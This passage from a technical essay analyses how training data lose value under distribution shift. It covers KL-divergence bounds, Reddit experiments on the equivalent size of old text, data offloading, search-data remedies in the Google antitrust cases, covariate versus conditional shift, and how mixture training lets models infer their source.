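$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(P_0\,\Big\|\int_0^t P_s\,\lambda_s\,ds\Big) \;\le\; \int_0^t \lambda_s\,\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_s)\,ds.$$

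The two sides can differ greatly. Suppose a coin came up heads 80% of the time ten years ago and has drifted steadily to 50% today, and that half the archive dates from ten years ago and half from today. The penalties for the two halves average 0.112 nats, the same as the penalty for data from about seven and a half years ago. But the pooled data contain 65% heads, so their penalty is only 0.047 nats and their equivalent time is five years.

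The existence claim still holds if the penalty changes continuously with age. The penalty is zero at age zero, and by the inequality the mixture's penalty cannot exceed the largest penalty in the period, so some age in between has the same penalty as the mixture. But this shows only that the losses match after infinite training data, while the definition requires equal losses after $n$ examples. Text from ten different years contains more names and phrases than text from any one year, so a model may need more of it to get equally close to its limiting loss. The equivalent time can therefore change with the size of the set.

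### Offloading and the flow of data

If the oldest records do more harm than good, a firm can improve its model by deleting them. Valavi and colleagues propose doing this in steps, a procedure they call sequential offloading. The firm removes the oldest batch, works out the equivalent time of what remains, and keeps the deletion if the smaller set has a larger equivalent size. It then tries the next-oldest batch. The companion study, *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2021), gives the condition for removing $n_0$ of $n$ examples as

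$$f_{n-n_0}(t^{**}, t^*) > \frac{n}{n-n_0},$$

where $f$ is the substitution function and the deletion moves the equivalent time from $t^*$ to the more recent $t^{**}$. Deleting a fifth of the data, for example, pays if the remaining examples are more than 1.25 times as valuable as the same number at the old equivalent time. The condition guarantees an improvement as long as effectiveness does not rise with the size of the set.

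Whether deletion helps depends on how much recent data the firm has. Suppose it holds equal numbers of tosses from the old fair coin and the current 55% coin. Pooling them gives an estimate centred on 52.5% heads, which has a penalty of about 0.00126 nats. With 500 tosses of each kind, the pooled set is worth about 285 current tosses, so deleting the old half raises the equivalent size to 500. With 50 of each kind, the pooled set is worth about 80 current tosses, so deletion lowers the equivalent size to 50. Keeping and deleting the old tosses work equally well at about 200 of each kind, where the old data reduce sampling error by as much as they add bias. Giving the old tosses an intermediate weight can do better than either option.

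These results lead to a distinction between a firm's stock of data, the amount it has stored, and its flow, the amount it collects per day or month. A firm that collects 100 examples a day needs 100 days of records to have 10,000 examples, while one that collects 1,000 a day needs only ten days, so its data have a lower penalty at the same sample size. Increasing the flow without shortening the period covered leaves the mixture and the penalty unchanged. The extra examples improve the model, but only up to the bound for that mixture. The firm must also remove old records to raise the bound.

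In the companion study, Valavi and colleagues add a theorem that data which lose value faster should have equivalent times closer to the present, because a firm will offload them more often. The proof has a gap because it compares a fast-changing and a slow-changing data set at the same two ages, whereas the offloading condition uses equivalent times, which generally differ between the two sets. The theory also assumes that equivalent size always falls with age. Seasonal data break this assumption, since last December's shopping records may predict this December better than June's do. The advice to favour recent data does not require the theorem or this assumption to hold in full, but a firm would have to test the advice on its own data before deleting anything.

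### The Reddit experiment

Valavi and colleagues measured equivalent size for next-word prediction on Reddit posts and comments written between 2006 and 2018. They describe the procedure in the supplement to the companion study. They dropped posts and comments with a score below 2 and grouped the rest by date, aiming for at least 100 million words per period. From each period they set aside development and test sets of at least 2 million words each. They divided the training text into nested sets of 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 40 million words, the largest of which is roughly 200 MB.

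The model was a small version of GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. It had 44.9 million parameters and six layers with eight attention heads each. The researchers chose this size so that the model could overfit even the largest training set but still train in at most about 32 hours on one graphics processor. They trained a separate model for each period and training-set size, and ended training when the loss on that period's development set stopped improving.

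They then tested every model on the test sets of all the other periods. For each test period, they fitted a power-law learning curve to the losses of the models trained on text from that period. They inverted this curve to convert the loss of a model from another period into the amount of text from the test period that would give the same loss. For example, if a model trained on 50 million old words has the same loss as one trained on 40 million current words, the effectiveness of the old text is 80%.

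Text lost value slowly. After seven years, 100 MB was worth about 50 MB of current text. In the measurements at day 2,920 (eight years), larger datasets lost a larger share of their value. Each equivalent size in the table is the product of the first two columns.

| Old text | Effectiveness after eight years | Equivalent size |
|---|---|---|
| 25 MB | 0.55 | 13.75 MB |
| 50 MB | 0.50 | 25 MB |
| 100 MB | 0.45 | 45 MB |
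| 200 MB | 0.40 | 80 MB |

Effectiveness falls as the amount of old text grows, which is consistent with the theory, but the last column shows no sign of a limit. Each doubling of the old text multiplied its equivalent size by about 1.8, and the gain was almost as large at the largest size as at the smallest. Someone predicting Reddit comments from eight-year-old text would have gained a lot by collecting more of it.

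How far away might the limit be? Assume that old text has the same learning curve as current text plus a fixed penalty $\delta$, and that the curve's excess loss is $cn^{-\beta}$. Effectiveness is then

$$\frac{\bar n_t(n)}{n} = \Big(1 + \frac{\delta}{c}\,n^{\beta}\Big)^{-1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.22$ this formula reproduces all four values in the table and implies that unlimited eight-year-old text is worth about 190 GB of current text, nearly a thousand times the largest training set. Exponents of 0.25 and 0.20 also match every value to within 0.02, but imply bounds of about 37 GB and 760 GB. A curve with no bound fits as well. If equivalent size grew forever as $n^{0.85}$, the four effectiveness values would be 0.55, 0.49, 0.44 and 0.40. The experiment therefore shows that old text loses value, but the evidence that its value is bounded comes from the theorem.

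Inverting a flat learning curve also magnifies errors in the measured loss. On a curve with exponent $\beta$, a 1% error in the excess loss changes the equivalent size by about $1/\beta$ percent, or about 4% when $\beta$ is 0.25. When most of the loss is entropy, a small percentage error in the total loss is a much larger percentage of the excess. On the hypothetical curve above, suppose a model has a total loss of 3 nats, of which 0.1 is excess. An error of 0.3% in the total loss is 0.009 nats, which could move the equivalent size from 100 million examples to as low as 71 million or as high as 146 million. Valavi and colleagues report that changing the batch size (the number of examples per training step) altered the final loss by less than 0.3%. They treated that as negligible and used the better model wherever they had tried both batch sizes. This seems reasonable for the loss itself,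 but a variation of that size matters more when the loss is converted to an equivalent size.

### Topics that age at different rates

In the companion study, Valavi and colleagues repeated the measurement for individual subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, using monthly periods from 2012 to 2018 and 100 MB training sets. They fitted an exponential curve $e^{-\mu t}$, with $t$ in years, to the effectiveness of each forum's text and reported the half-life, the time the curve takes to fall to one half. The last column gives the share of value lost each year, calculated from their decay rates.

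| Subreddit | Half-life (years) | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| History | 168.9 | 0.4% |
| Relationship | 66.7 | 1.0% |
| Technology | 12.8 | 5.3% |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 | 8.1% |
| NFL (American football) | 6.9 | 9.5% |
| Politics | 4.6 | 14.0% |
| NBA (basketball) | 3.7 | 17.2% |
| World news | 3.0 | 20.8% |
| Hockey | 2.8 | 21.7% |

The order is plausible, since people discuss the Roman Empire in much the same words every year, while conversations about world news depend on recent events. But the figure for history is hard to take literally because it extrapolates from less than seven years of data to well over a century. It supports only the claim that the forum's text lost very little value during the period measured.

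An exponential curve also hides sudden and seasonal changes in value. The politics text from October 2012 kept most of its value for over two years, lost much of it during 2015, and reached its lowest point in February 2016, during the US presidential primaries. Hockey text rose and fell in value with the season. Valavi and colleagues describe these changes but fit only the overall trend. For a firm deciding when to retrain, the sudden drop in politics may matter more than the half-life, and the fitted curve would not have predicted it.

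The explanations for the differences between sports are weaker. The companion study attributes the faster decay of basketball text to the number of games, since each NBA team plays 82 per season and each NFL team played 16. But baseball teams play 162, and baseball text has a half-life of 5.7 years, longer than basketball's. The study attributes this to baseball players' longer careers, which mean the names change less often. This may be true, but with so few sports, adding a second factor can explain almost any exception.

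Part of the difference between topics could come from their learning curves rather than how fast they change. Suppose the shift raises the excess loss by 10% on two forums. If the exponent of the learning curve is 0.25 on one and 0.15 on the other, effectiveness is 0.68 on the first and 0.53 on the second. Valavi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on how the algorithm's accuracy scales with data, and give this as a reason not to compare firms that use different algorithms. They use the same model for every subreddit, but the learning curves could still differ in steepness because some topics may be harder to learn than others. A half-life therefore depends on both the text and the model.

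Evidence from weather forecasting points in the same general direction. *Development of an offline and online hybrid model* (2024) describes a neural network for use with the Integrated Forecasting System, a numerical weather model. In one test, the researchers trained the same network on progressively fewer days, taking either the oldest days, the most recent ones, or days spread evenly over the whole record. The most recent days gave lower errors than the oldest in almost all cases, and more data improved the network under each strategy. The test shows that recency matters outside text, but it does not express the difference as an equivalent amount of data or estimate a limit on what old data are worth.

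Old examples can also be more valuable than their average effectiveness suggests. *Temporal-Decay Shapley* (2026), a method for valuing individual examples in time-ordered training data, assumes that recent examples usually matter more for short-term accuracy, but it allows for old examples that contain long-term regularities or extreme events. For example, a flood from thirty years ago may be the only one on record. Sequential offloading would delete it along with the rest of its year if that improved the average loss, even if the model became worse at predicting the next flood.

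### Stored data and competition

Economists and regulators have long debated whether large datasets protect dominant firms. The usual argument is that more data make a better product, which attracts more users, who produce more data. Valavi and colleagues accept this cycle but argue that ageing weakens the part that depends on stored data, since a competitor does not need to match a stock that has lost much of its value. The companion study adds that if the flow of new data is what matters, the firm with the most active users still has an advantage, because it collects the most new data every day. Valavi and colleagues therefore ask regulators to use models that include the flow of data in markets where data age quickly.

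The Google search antitrust case is a practical example. In August 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google illegally maintains a monopoly in general search. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that a remedy decision in September 2025 and a final judgment in December require Google to share its search index and some user data with qualified competitors. The court limited the index data to a single snapshot, reasoning that competitors could use it to develop their own technology. The Knight-Georgetown Institute objects that Google's advantage lies in knowing which pages to crawl again, because its users' behaviour shows which pages have changed recently and which are important. Without those signals, a list of pages starts to go out of date the day it is delivered.

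In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to share anonymized search data with eligible rivals, including AI chatbots with search functions, starting in January 2027 (Pala, 2026, *EU orders Google to open Android AI features, share search data*). Rivals will get daily records and five years of access, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*. This design fits the argument for a continuing flow of data, although the Commission justified it partly by the large amount of data Google has accumulated over many years.

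The US court did not regard Google's accumulated data as obsolete. In a passage that Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* reproduces, the court says Google continuously uses its data to decide which pages to crawl, organize the index, keep results fresh and run experiments. Equivalent size does not capture most of these uses, because it measures the loss on a single prediction task. Old data can also help a firm obtain new data. If ten years of records improved Google's results, they helped it win the users who now supply its daily flow of data, so the stock keeps some competitive value even after the records have aged.

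*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) uses internal logs from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to estimate how much a rival would gain from more search data. The rate at which users clicked on a result for a new query rose with the logarithm of the cumulative number of queries. On this curve, access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. In simulations, sharing the data had little effect on market shares, partly because users in the accompanying field experiment responded only weakly to the quality of results. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it needs strong assumptions. They also disclose that three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research and that a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

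Their result is about diminishing returns, which occur even if the distribution never changes. A logarithmic curve rises without limit, though ever more slowly, while the KL penalty caps what any amount of old data can achieve. The estimate is based on cumulative queries and doesn't separate old from recent ones, so it cannot show whether a rival would gain more from a daily feed than from a single copy of the same size.

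## The case that conditional prediction and broad data make the penalty small

The value of old data is bounded only if the model's penalty persists, and under some conditions there is no penalty. Many models predict only part of each outcome, such as whether an email is spam, so changes in the other parts do not add to their loss. Large training sets also mix many sources. If the target is one of them, a model can recognize it from the text so far and predict accordingly.

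### Predicting only the outputs

The chain rule splits $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_t)$ into a term for the inputs and an average term for the outputs given the inputs. A spam filter does not assign probabilities to emails, only to labels. Its training maximizes the likelihood of the labels given the emails. If $Q(y|x)$ is the filter's probability for label $y$ on email $x$, its loss on the target is

$$\sum_x P_0(x)\,H\big(P_0(y|x)\big) + \sum_x P_0(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(y|x)\,\|\,Q(y|x)\big).$$

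With unlimited data and a well-specified model family, $Q(y|x)$ tends to $P_t(y|x)$ for every input that occurs in training. The penalty is then only the second term of the chain rule, which is zero under covariate shift.

Suppose that 10% of emails are about travel in January and 40% in July, and that 20% of travel emails are spam in both months. A model that also predicts the topic has a penalty of $0.4\ln 4 + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} = 0.311$ nats per email, while the filter has no penalty. If 40% of the travel emails in July are spam instead, the filter's penalty is $0.4 \times 0.105 = 0.042$ nats per email.

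A language model predicts each word of a text and then uses it as input for predicting every later word. When the loss is averaged over all the words, the penalty therefore includes the whole divergence. A change in what users ask adds no penalty by itself if the loss covers only the model's answers, as in a question-answering service.

The argument fails for inputs that never occur in training, where $P_t(y|x)$ is undefined. According to *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021), predictions for these inputs have no guarantee unless the model has other built-in assumptions. For example, if the model assumes a straight line, training points between 0 and 1 determine its prediction at 5.

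Federici and colleagues also prove that some penalty is unavoidable under conditional shift. They pool the training and test examples and measure the shift as $I(y;s|x)$, the information that the label $y$ carries about whether an example came from the training set ($s$), once the input $x$ is known. Let $\alpha$ be the smaller of the two sets' shares of the pool. For every model, the training and test errors (both measured as KL divergences) sum to at least $I(y;s|x)/(1-\alpha)$. A model that fits the training data perfectly therefore has a test error of at least this amount. In their example, a model predicts cholesterol from blood pressure but learns only from patients who complained of chest pain, so it overestimates cholesterol at every blood pressure. The bound is generally lower than the exact penalty of a maximum-likelihood fit, but it holds however the model is trained.

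### How fast the error falls under covariate shift

Training on the wrong inputs can slow learning even when it leaves no lasting penalty. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) find that the slowdown depends on two Fisher information matrices. Each matrix averages the second derivatives of the log loss at the true parameters, over the training inputs for $\mathcal I_S$ ($S$ for source) and over the target inputs for $\mathcal I_T$.

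The training inputs determine how precisely the data fix the parameters, so the errors of the estimate have covariance $\mathcal I_S^{-1}/n$. The target inputs determine how much those errors matter, because a small parameter error $e$ raises the target loss by about $\tfrac12 e^\top \mathcal I_T\, e$. Averaging over the errors gives an expected excess loss of about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1})}{2n}.$$

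Without a shift the two matrices are equal, so the product of one with the inverse of the other is the identity. Its trace is the number of parameters $d$, which gives the classical $d/(2n)$.

Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for finite samples. Once $n$ passes a threshold, the excess loss is with high probability at most a constant times $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\mathcal I_S^{-1})/n$, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no method can do much better from the same data, because for any estimator, some parameter value near the reference point gives an expected excess loss of at least $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\mathcal I_S^{-1})/(50n)$.

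In their linear regression example, the training inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, and the target inputs have mean $v$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The trace is then $\|v\|^2 + \sigma^2 d$. With ten inputs ($d = 10$), $\sigma = 1$ and $\|v\| = 10$, the trace is 110, compared with 10 without the shift. The model therefore needs eleven times as many examples to reach the same loss, so 1,100 training examples are worth about 100 target examples, and 11 million are worth about a million. Each training example is still worth one eleventh of a target example however large the training set becomes, whereas with a lasting penalty that fraction would fall towards zero.

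The trace is finite only if the training inputs vary in every direction that affects the prediction. If no training email has an attachment, the data contain no information about how attachments should affect the prediction, so $\mathcal I_S$ has no inverse. Adding more emails without attachments does not help.

Ge and colleagues argue that the theory is increasingly relevant because large models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. This is only partly convincing, because the theorem keeps the number of parameters fixed and requires $\mathcal I_S$ to be invertible, a condition that large networks generally violate. Ge and colleagues themselves cite a proof by Cong Ma, Reese Pathak and Martin Wainwright that unweighted fitting can be suboptimal under covariate shift in a much more flexible, nonparametric class of models. A model flexible enough to be well specified may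 therefore not meet the theorem's assumptions.

### Fitting a straight line to a curve

If the model family is misspecified, covariate shift can leave a lasting penalty even when the relation between input and output stays the same. Suppose the input is 0, 1 or 2 and the output is the square of the input plus normal noise with variance one. The model is a straight line with the same noise, so its excess loss is half the mean squared difference between the line and the square of the input.

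| Input | Training frequency | Target frequency | True mean | Line fitted to training data | Best line for the target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.95 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 4 | 3.05 | 3.79 | 4.5 |

With unlimited training data, the fitted line has an excess loss of 0.244 nats on the target. The best line for the target has an excess of 0.095 nats, so the remaining 0.149 nats come from training on the wrong inputs. The fitted line is much too low at input 2, which is rare in training and common in the target. A test on held-out data from the training distribution would not reveal this problem, because the line's excess there is 0.095 nats, the lowest any line can reach.

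The last column shows the standard remedy, importance weighting, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed in 2000. It multiplies the loss on each training example by $w(x) = P_0(x)/P_t(x)$. Since

$$\sum_x P_t(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x P_0(x)\,\ell(x)$$

for any loss $\ell$, the weighted training loss is an unbiased estimate of the target loss. The fit therefore tends to the best line for the target, and the 0.149 nats disappear. Computing the weights requires examples of target inputs but not their labels.

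Weighting increases variance because it relies heavily on a few examples. Ge and colleagues bound the excess loss of the weighted fit by a similar trace, in which the squared weights multiply the noise. If the true relation in this example had been a straight line, the trace would be 3.15 without weights and 4.72 with them, so weighting would require 50% more data for the same loss. Ge and colleagues recount that Shimodaira had already shown that no choice of weights beats equal weights in large samples when the family is well specified. On the curve, the extra variance hardly matters, because with 1,000 examples the weighted fit has a sampling error of about 0.003 nats, far less than the 0.149 nats that weighting removes.

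In a census experiment in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a classifier to predict employment from data that overrepresented people aged 25 or younger. Reweighting the data raised its accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. In a second test, the training data contained nobody older than 25, so reweighting could not have corrected the mismatch. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

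Long texts make the weights extreme. If the two distributions differ by only 0.01 nats per word, a typical target document of 1,000 words has a weight of about e^10, or about 22,000. A handful of training documents would then determine the fit. Ge and colleagues' guarantee for weighted fitting requires an upper limit on the weights, but their result for unweighted fitting does not.

If a large network can bring the loss on every training example close to zero, any weighted average of those losses is also close to zero. Many parameter settings may achieve this, and the weights on the examples no longer determine which one training finds. Stopping early or penalizing large parameters can restore some of their influence. The problem is less serious for language models that see most of their training text only once, because they do not reach such a low loss on every passage.

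### When the target is part of the training mixture

The argument for broad training data does not require the conditional distributions to stay the same. Suppose a share $a$ of the training documents comes from $P_0$ and the rest from any other sources, with combined distribution $R$. For every document $x$,

$$P_t(x) = a\,P_0(x) + (1-a)\,R(x) \;\ge\; a\,P_0(x).$$

The ratio $P_0(x)/P_t(x)$ is therefore at most $1/a$ for every document that $P_0$ can produce, and averaging its logarithm gives

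$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_t) = \sum_x P_0(x)\ln\frac{P_0(x)}{P_t(x)} \;\le\; \ln\frac1a.$$

If a fraction $a$ of the training documents come from the target, the penalty is at most $\ln(1/a)$ nats per document, whatever the other documents contain. The penalty equals this bound if the other documents' distribution has no overlap with the target, and any overlap makes it smaller. When $a$ is 1%, the bound is $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats. Spread over a document of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 0.0046 nats per token, which raises perplexity by less than half a percent.

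| Target's share of training documents | Limit per document (nats) | Per token, 20 tokens | Per token, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.115 | 0.0023 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.230 | 0.0046 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 0.461 | 0.0092 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.691 | 0.0138 |

To keep the penalty this low, a model has to infer the source from the text so far. Its prediction for the next token is an average of the predictions suited to each source, weighted by how probable that source is given the earlier tokens. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the text $x$ so far came from the target is $aP_0(x)/P_t(x)$. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

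$$\ln\frac{P_0(x)}{P_t(x)} = \ln\frac1a + \ln \Pr(\text{target}\,|\,x).$$

The left-hand side is the total extra loss on the text so far. It starts at zero, when the probability of the target is still $a$, and approaches $\ln(1/a)$ as that probability approaches 1. Once the model has identified the source, further tokens add almost no extra loss.

Suppose each training document is a series of tosses of one coin. In 1% of the documents the coin comes up heads 80% of the time, and in the rest it is fair. The target contains only documents from the biased coin. A model that ignored earlier tosses would predict 50.3% heads every time, for a penalty of 0.189 nats per toss, or 189 nats over 1,000 tosses. A model that uses the earlier tosses has a total penalty of at most 4.6 nats. The odds start at 99 to 1 against the biased coin, and each of its tosses shifts the log odds towards it by 0.193 nats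 on average, so the two coins become equally likely after about 24 tosses.

The two arguments reinforce each other when the model is scored only on its answer to a prompt. By the chain rule, the upper bound of $\ln(1/a)$ applies to the total penalty on the prompt and the answer. When a long prompt reveals the source, most of that penalty falls on the prompt, which isn't scored.

### Experiments on inferring the source

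The optimal predictor infers the source in this way, but a trained network only approximates it. According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), Xie and colleagues showed in 2022 that an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of hidden Markov models can learn from its prompt by implicit Bayesian inference. A hidden Markov model generates text from a sequence of unobserved states. The result assumes that the sources are distinguishable and sufficiently regular, and it does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

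More recently, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) compared networks with the exact optimum in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*. They generated each document by picking one of $D$ topics at random and drawing every token independently from that topic's word frequencies. Each topic makes up a share $1/D$ of the training documents, so having to identify the topic adds about $\ln D$ nats to the total loss on a document, or 3.5 nats for 32 topics. A one-layer transformer (the network design behind most language models) trained on 32 topics matched the optimal predictor at each position.

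With 8,192 topics, the transformer instead followed Laplace's add-one rule, applied to the tokens of the current document. This rule works equally well for topics outside the training set, but it learns more slowly than a predictor that can identify a known topic. For a new topic, the classical formula gives an excess loss of about $(K-1)/(2t)$ after $t$ tokens, where $K$ is the vocabulary size and $t$ is much larger than $K$. For a known topic, the excess loss of a predictor that can identify it falls exponentially once the context is long enough to do so.

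*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also reports these two kinds of behaviour in three settings where models learn a mixture of tasks. The models sometimes predict as if the training tasks were the only possible ones, and sometimes generalize to the wider distribution those tasks came from.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested how closely transformers approach the exact Bayesian prediction. They trained one model on sequences of coin tosses with a bias of either 20% or 80%, and another on sequences with every possible bias. By the mixture argument, not knowing which of two equally likely coins is being tossed adds at most one bit to the total loss. Over 256 predictions on the two coins, the first model's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, and the exact Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits. The researchers also trained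 transformers on an equal mixture of three families of sources with 64 symbols. In two runs, four-layer models were within 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits of the Bayesian prediction after four tokens, when the family may still be uncertain.

These results show that small transformers can infer an artificial source almost optimally. Natural text has no complete list of sources with known shares, so a large language model cannot be compared with an exact Bayesian prediction. The experiments make it plausible that such a model comes close to the mixture bound, but they do not measure the gap.

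### Targets outside the mixture, and short texts

If the target has no share in the training data, $a$ is zero and the limit $\ln(1/a)$ is infinite. This is the usual case for text written after the training data were collected. A related source in the mixture may still help. Let $P'$ be a source with share $a$ that resembles the target. Then $P_t(x) \ge a\,P'(x)$, and the same steps as before give

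$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_t) \;\le\; \ln\frac1a + \mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P').$$

The first term doesn't depend on a document's length, but the second generally grows with it. Suppose this year's news makes up 1% of the training documents and next year's differs from it by 0.01 nats per token. The limit is 14.6 nats for a document of 1,000 tokens and 104.6 nats for one of 10,000. The actual growth may be slower, for example because a new name becomes easier to predict once it has appeared in an article. Broad data help to the extent that they include a source close to the new one.

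Feder and Urbanke measured a case in which context did not help. They trained transformers on sequences of 64 symbols, each representing a pair of coordinates that followed independent Markov chains. They then tested them on sequences with the symbols' labels shuffled at random, which made the coordinates dependent, unlike in any source in the training family. After 1,024 tokens, a two-layer transformer still had an excess loss of 2.309 bits per token, compared with 2.299 bits for the exact Bayesian predictor for the training family and a limit, calculated in advance, of 2.237 bits. With less predictable chains, the transformer's excess loss was 1.040 bits per token.

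More training on the old mixture can increase the loss on a new source. Cagnetta and Christensen trained a one-layer transformer on documents from 512 topics. As the number of documents grew, the loss on a new topic first fell as the model learned the general add-one rule, then rose as it learned the specific topics. The models trained on 32 topics did worse on a new topic than uniform guessing. In their theory, a model specializes once the training tokens outnumber the $DK$ word frequencies of all the topics, so a broader mixture delays specialization. Broad data may therefore help partly because the model has not yet reached the limit of maximum-likelihood training.

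The mixture bound is also weak for short texts. If the target source makes up 1% of the training data, the bound allows a penalty of up to 0.23 nats per token on a 20-token search query, which would raise perplexity by about 26%. The actual penalty may be much lower if the sources use similar words, but the bound does not guarantee this.

### Which kind of shift causes real losses

Conditional prediction removes the penalty only if the relation between input and output is stable. Cai and colleagues test this with a method that splits a drop in accuracy into a part due to a change in the inputs and a part due to a change in the relation. The method can compare the relation in the training and target data only on inputs that occur in both, so it constructs a shared input distribution proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, where $p$ and $q$ are the training and target frequencies. A classifier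 that distinguishes training inputs from target inputs provides the weights needed to estimate this distribution.

The drop then has three parts. The first is the change in accuracy from the training inputs to the shared inputs, with the training relation unchanged. The second comes from replacing the training relation with the target relation on the shared inputs. The third comes from moving from the shared inputs to the target inputs, including those that were rare in training. Cai and colleagues attribute the first and third parts to input shift and the second to conditional shift.

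They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, deliberately withholding people's education to create a conditional shift, and applied it in Maryland. Conditional shift accounted for 6.29 percentage points of the drop, and the two parts of input shift accounted for 0.78 and 1.35 points. Adding education back raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. Because they created the conditional shift themselves, the experiment tests the method but does not show how common such shifts are.

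The result was the opposite for satellite images, where the training data were older than the target data and covered regions in different proportions. Under standard training, the two parts of input shift accounted for 2.82 and 4.62 points of the drop, and conditional shift accounted for −0.04 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The inputs here were features that the network had computed from the images. Cai and colleagues also tried training a network to produce features with similar distributions in both data sets. This reduced the two input parts to 0.25 and 1.49 points, but conditional shift rose to 5.29 points and accuracy on the target did not improve. The split between input shift and conditional shift therefore depends on what information the model uses as well as on how the world has changed.

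In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues applied the same method to tabular census and traffic data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. In 87.2% of 169 pairs of training and target sets with a drop of more than 8 points, conditional shift accounted for over half of the drop. The paper's introduction puts the share of mainly conditional cases at 80%. The table shows the cases they selected as illustrations.

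| Prediction task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from conditional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
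| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last case by changing the age mix within California. The only shift over time was mostly an input shift, so the high share for moves between places may not carry over to data that have merely aged. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) expands the study to 172 pairs from eight data sets. It again finds that conditional shift is the most common, and that algorithms designed to be robust do no better than ordinary ones. Because it builds on the earlier study, it is not independent confirmation.

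These percentages divide the drop in accuracy, not the KL penalty. Part of the drop can come from inputs that are harder for any model to predict. A comparison with a model trained on target data would exclude that part. Liu and colleagues made that comparison on several common benchmarks where the groups differ in sex and race, and found a small gap. In those cases, most of what the model learned from one group also applied to the other.

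Missing variables are the usual explanation for conditional shift in tables. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives the same explanation and adds that input shifts are more common in image recognition, where people label similar images consistently. Liu and colleagues expect conditional shift to be weaker in language too, because a text usually contains most of the information needed to predict the output. This is less certain for next-word prediction. For example, a sentence about the prime minister often omits the date, which makes the date a missing variable. Adding the date would turn part of the conditional shift into an input shift, but a model trained on old text has never seen the new dates.

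In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) reply to Ge and colleagues that real settings are rarely well specified, because unrecorded variables affect both inputs and outputs. A change in such a variable breaks the covariate-shift assumption, so the penalty can persist even when the model family contains both the old and the new relation between inputs and outputs. Reddy and colleagues recommend adding variables that carry information about the hidden ones, even if they do not cause the outcome. On public tabular data, a tree-based model averaged 69.9% accuracy on new distributions with only clearly causal variables and 77.0% with all variables. A small neural network's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 73.8% when arguably causal variables were added, then fell to 73.3% with all variables.

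However, more information does not always reduce conditional shift. Federici and colleagues give an example with two input variables in which the output's relation to the first stays the same across distributions, but its relation to both together changes. A model that uses both variables generally has a lasting penalty that a model using only the first avoids.

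## The case for weighting, forgetting and updating

The limit theorem describes a model that is trained with equal weight on every example and never updated afterwards. A modeller can instead give old examples less weight than new ones, or drop them, and keep training as new data arrive. On this view, the KL penalty comes from one particular way of training, and a better procedure can keep it small as long as some data from the target distribution are available.

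### Whether old data do harm

Suppose the target is a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the modeller has $n = 100$ examples from it. There is also an unlimited supply of old data with the same variance, but their mean $\mu_t$ is off by $b = 0.2$. The estimate can combine the target sample's average $\bar x$ with the old mean:

$$\hat\mu = (1-w)\,\bar x + w\,\mu_t.$$

This is weighted maximum likelihood, which multiplies the log loss of every old example by the same constant before adding up the losses. The average $\bar x$ has variance $1/n$ and the old mean has a bias of $b$, so the expected squared error is

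$$\frac{(1-w)^2}{n} + w^2b^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight and its error:

$$w^* = \frac{1/n}{1/n + b^2} = \frac{0.01}{0.01+0.04} = 0.2, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{1}{n + 1/b^2} = \frac{1}{125} = 0.008.$$

For a normal model with the correct variance, the excess log loss in nats is half the squared error.

| Weight on old data | How it arises | Squared error | Excess loss (nats) |
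|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Target data only | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | Best weight | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 0.4 | Break-even point | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 1 | Old data only, or plain pooling | 0.040 | 0.020 |

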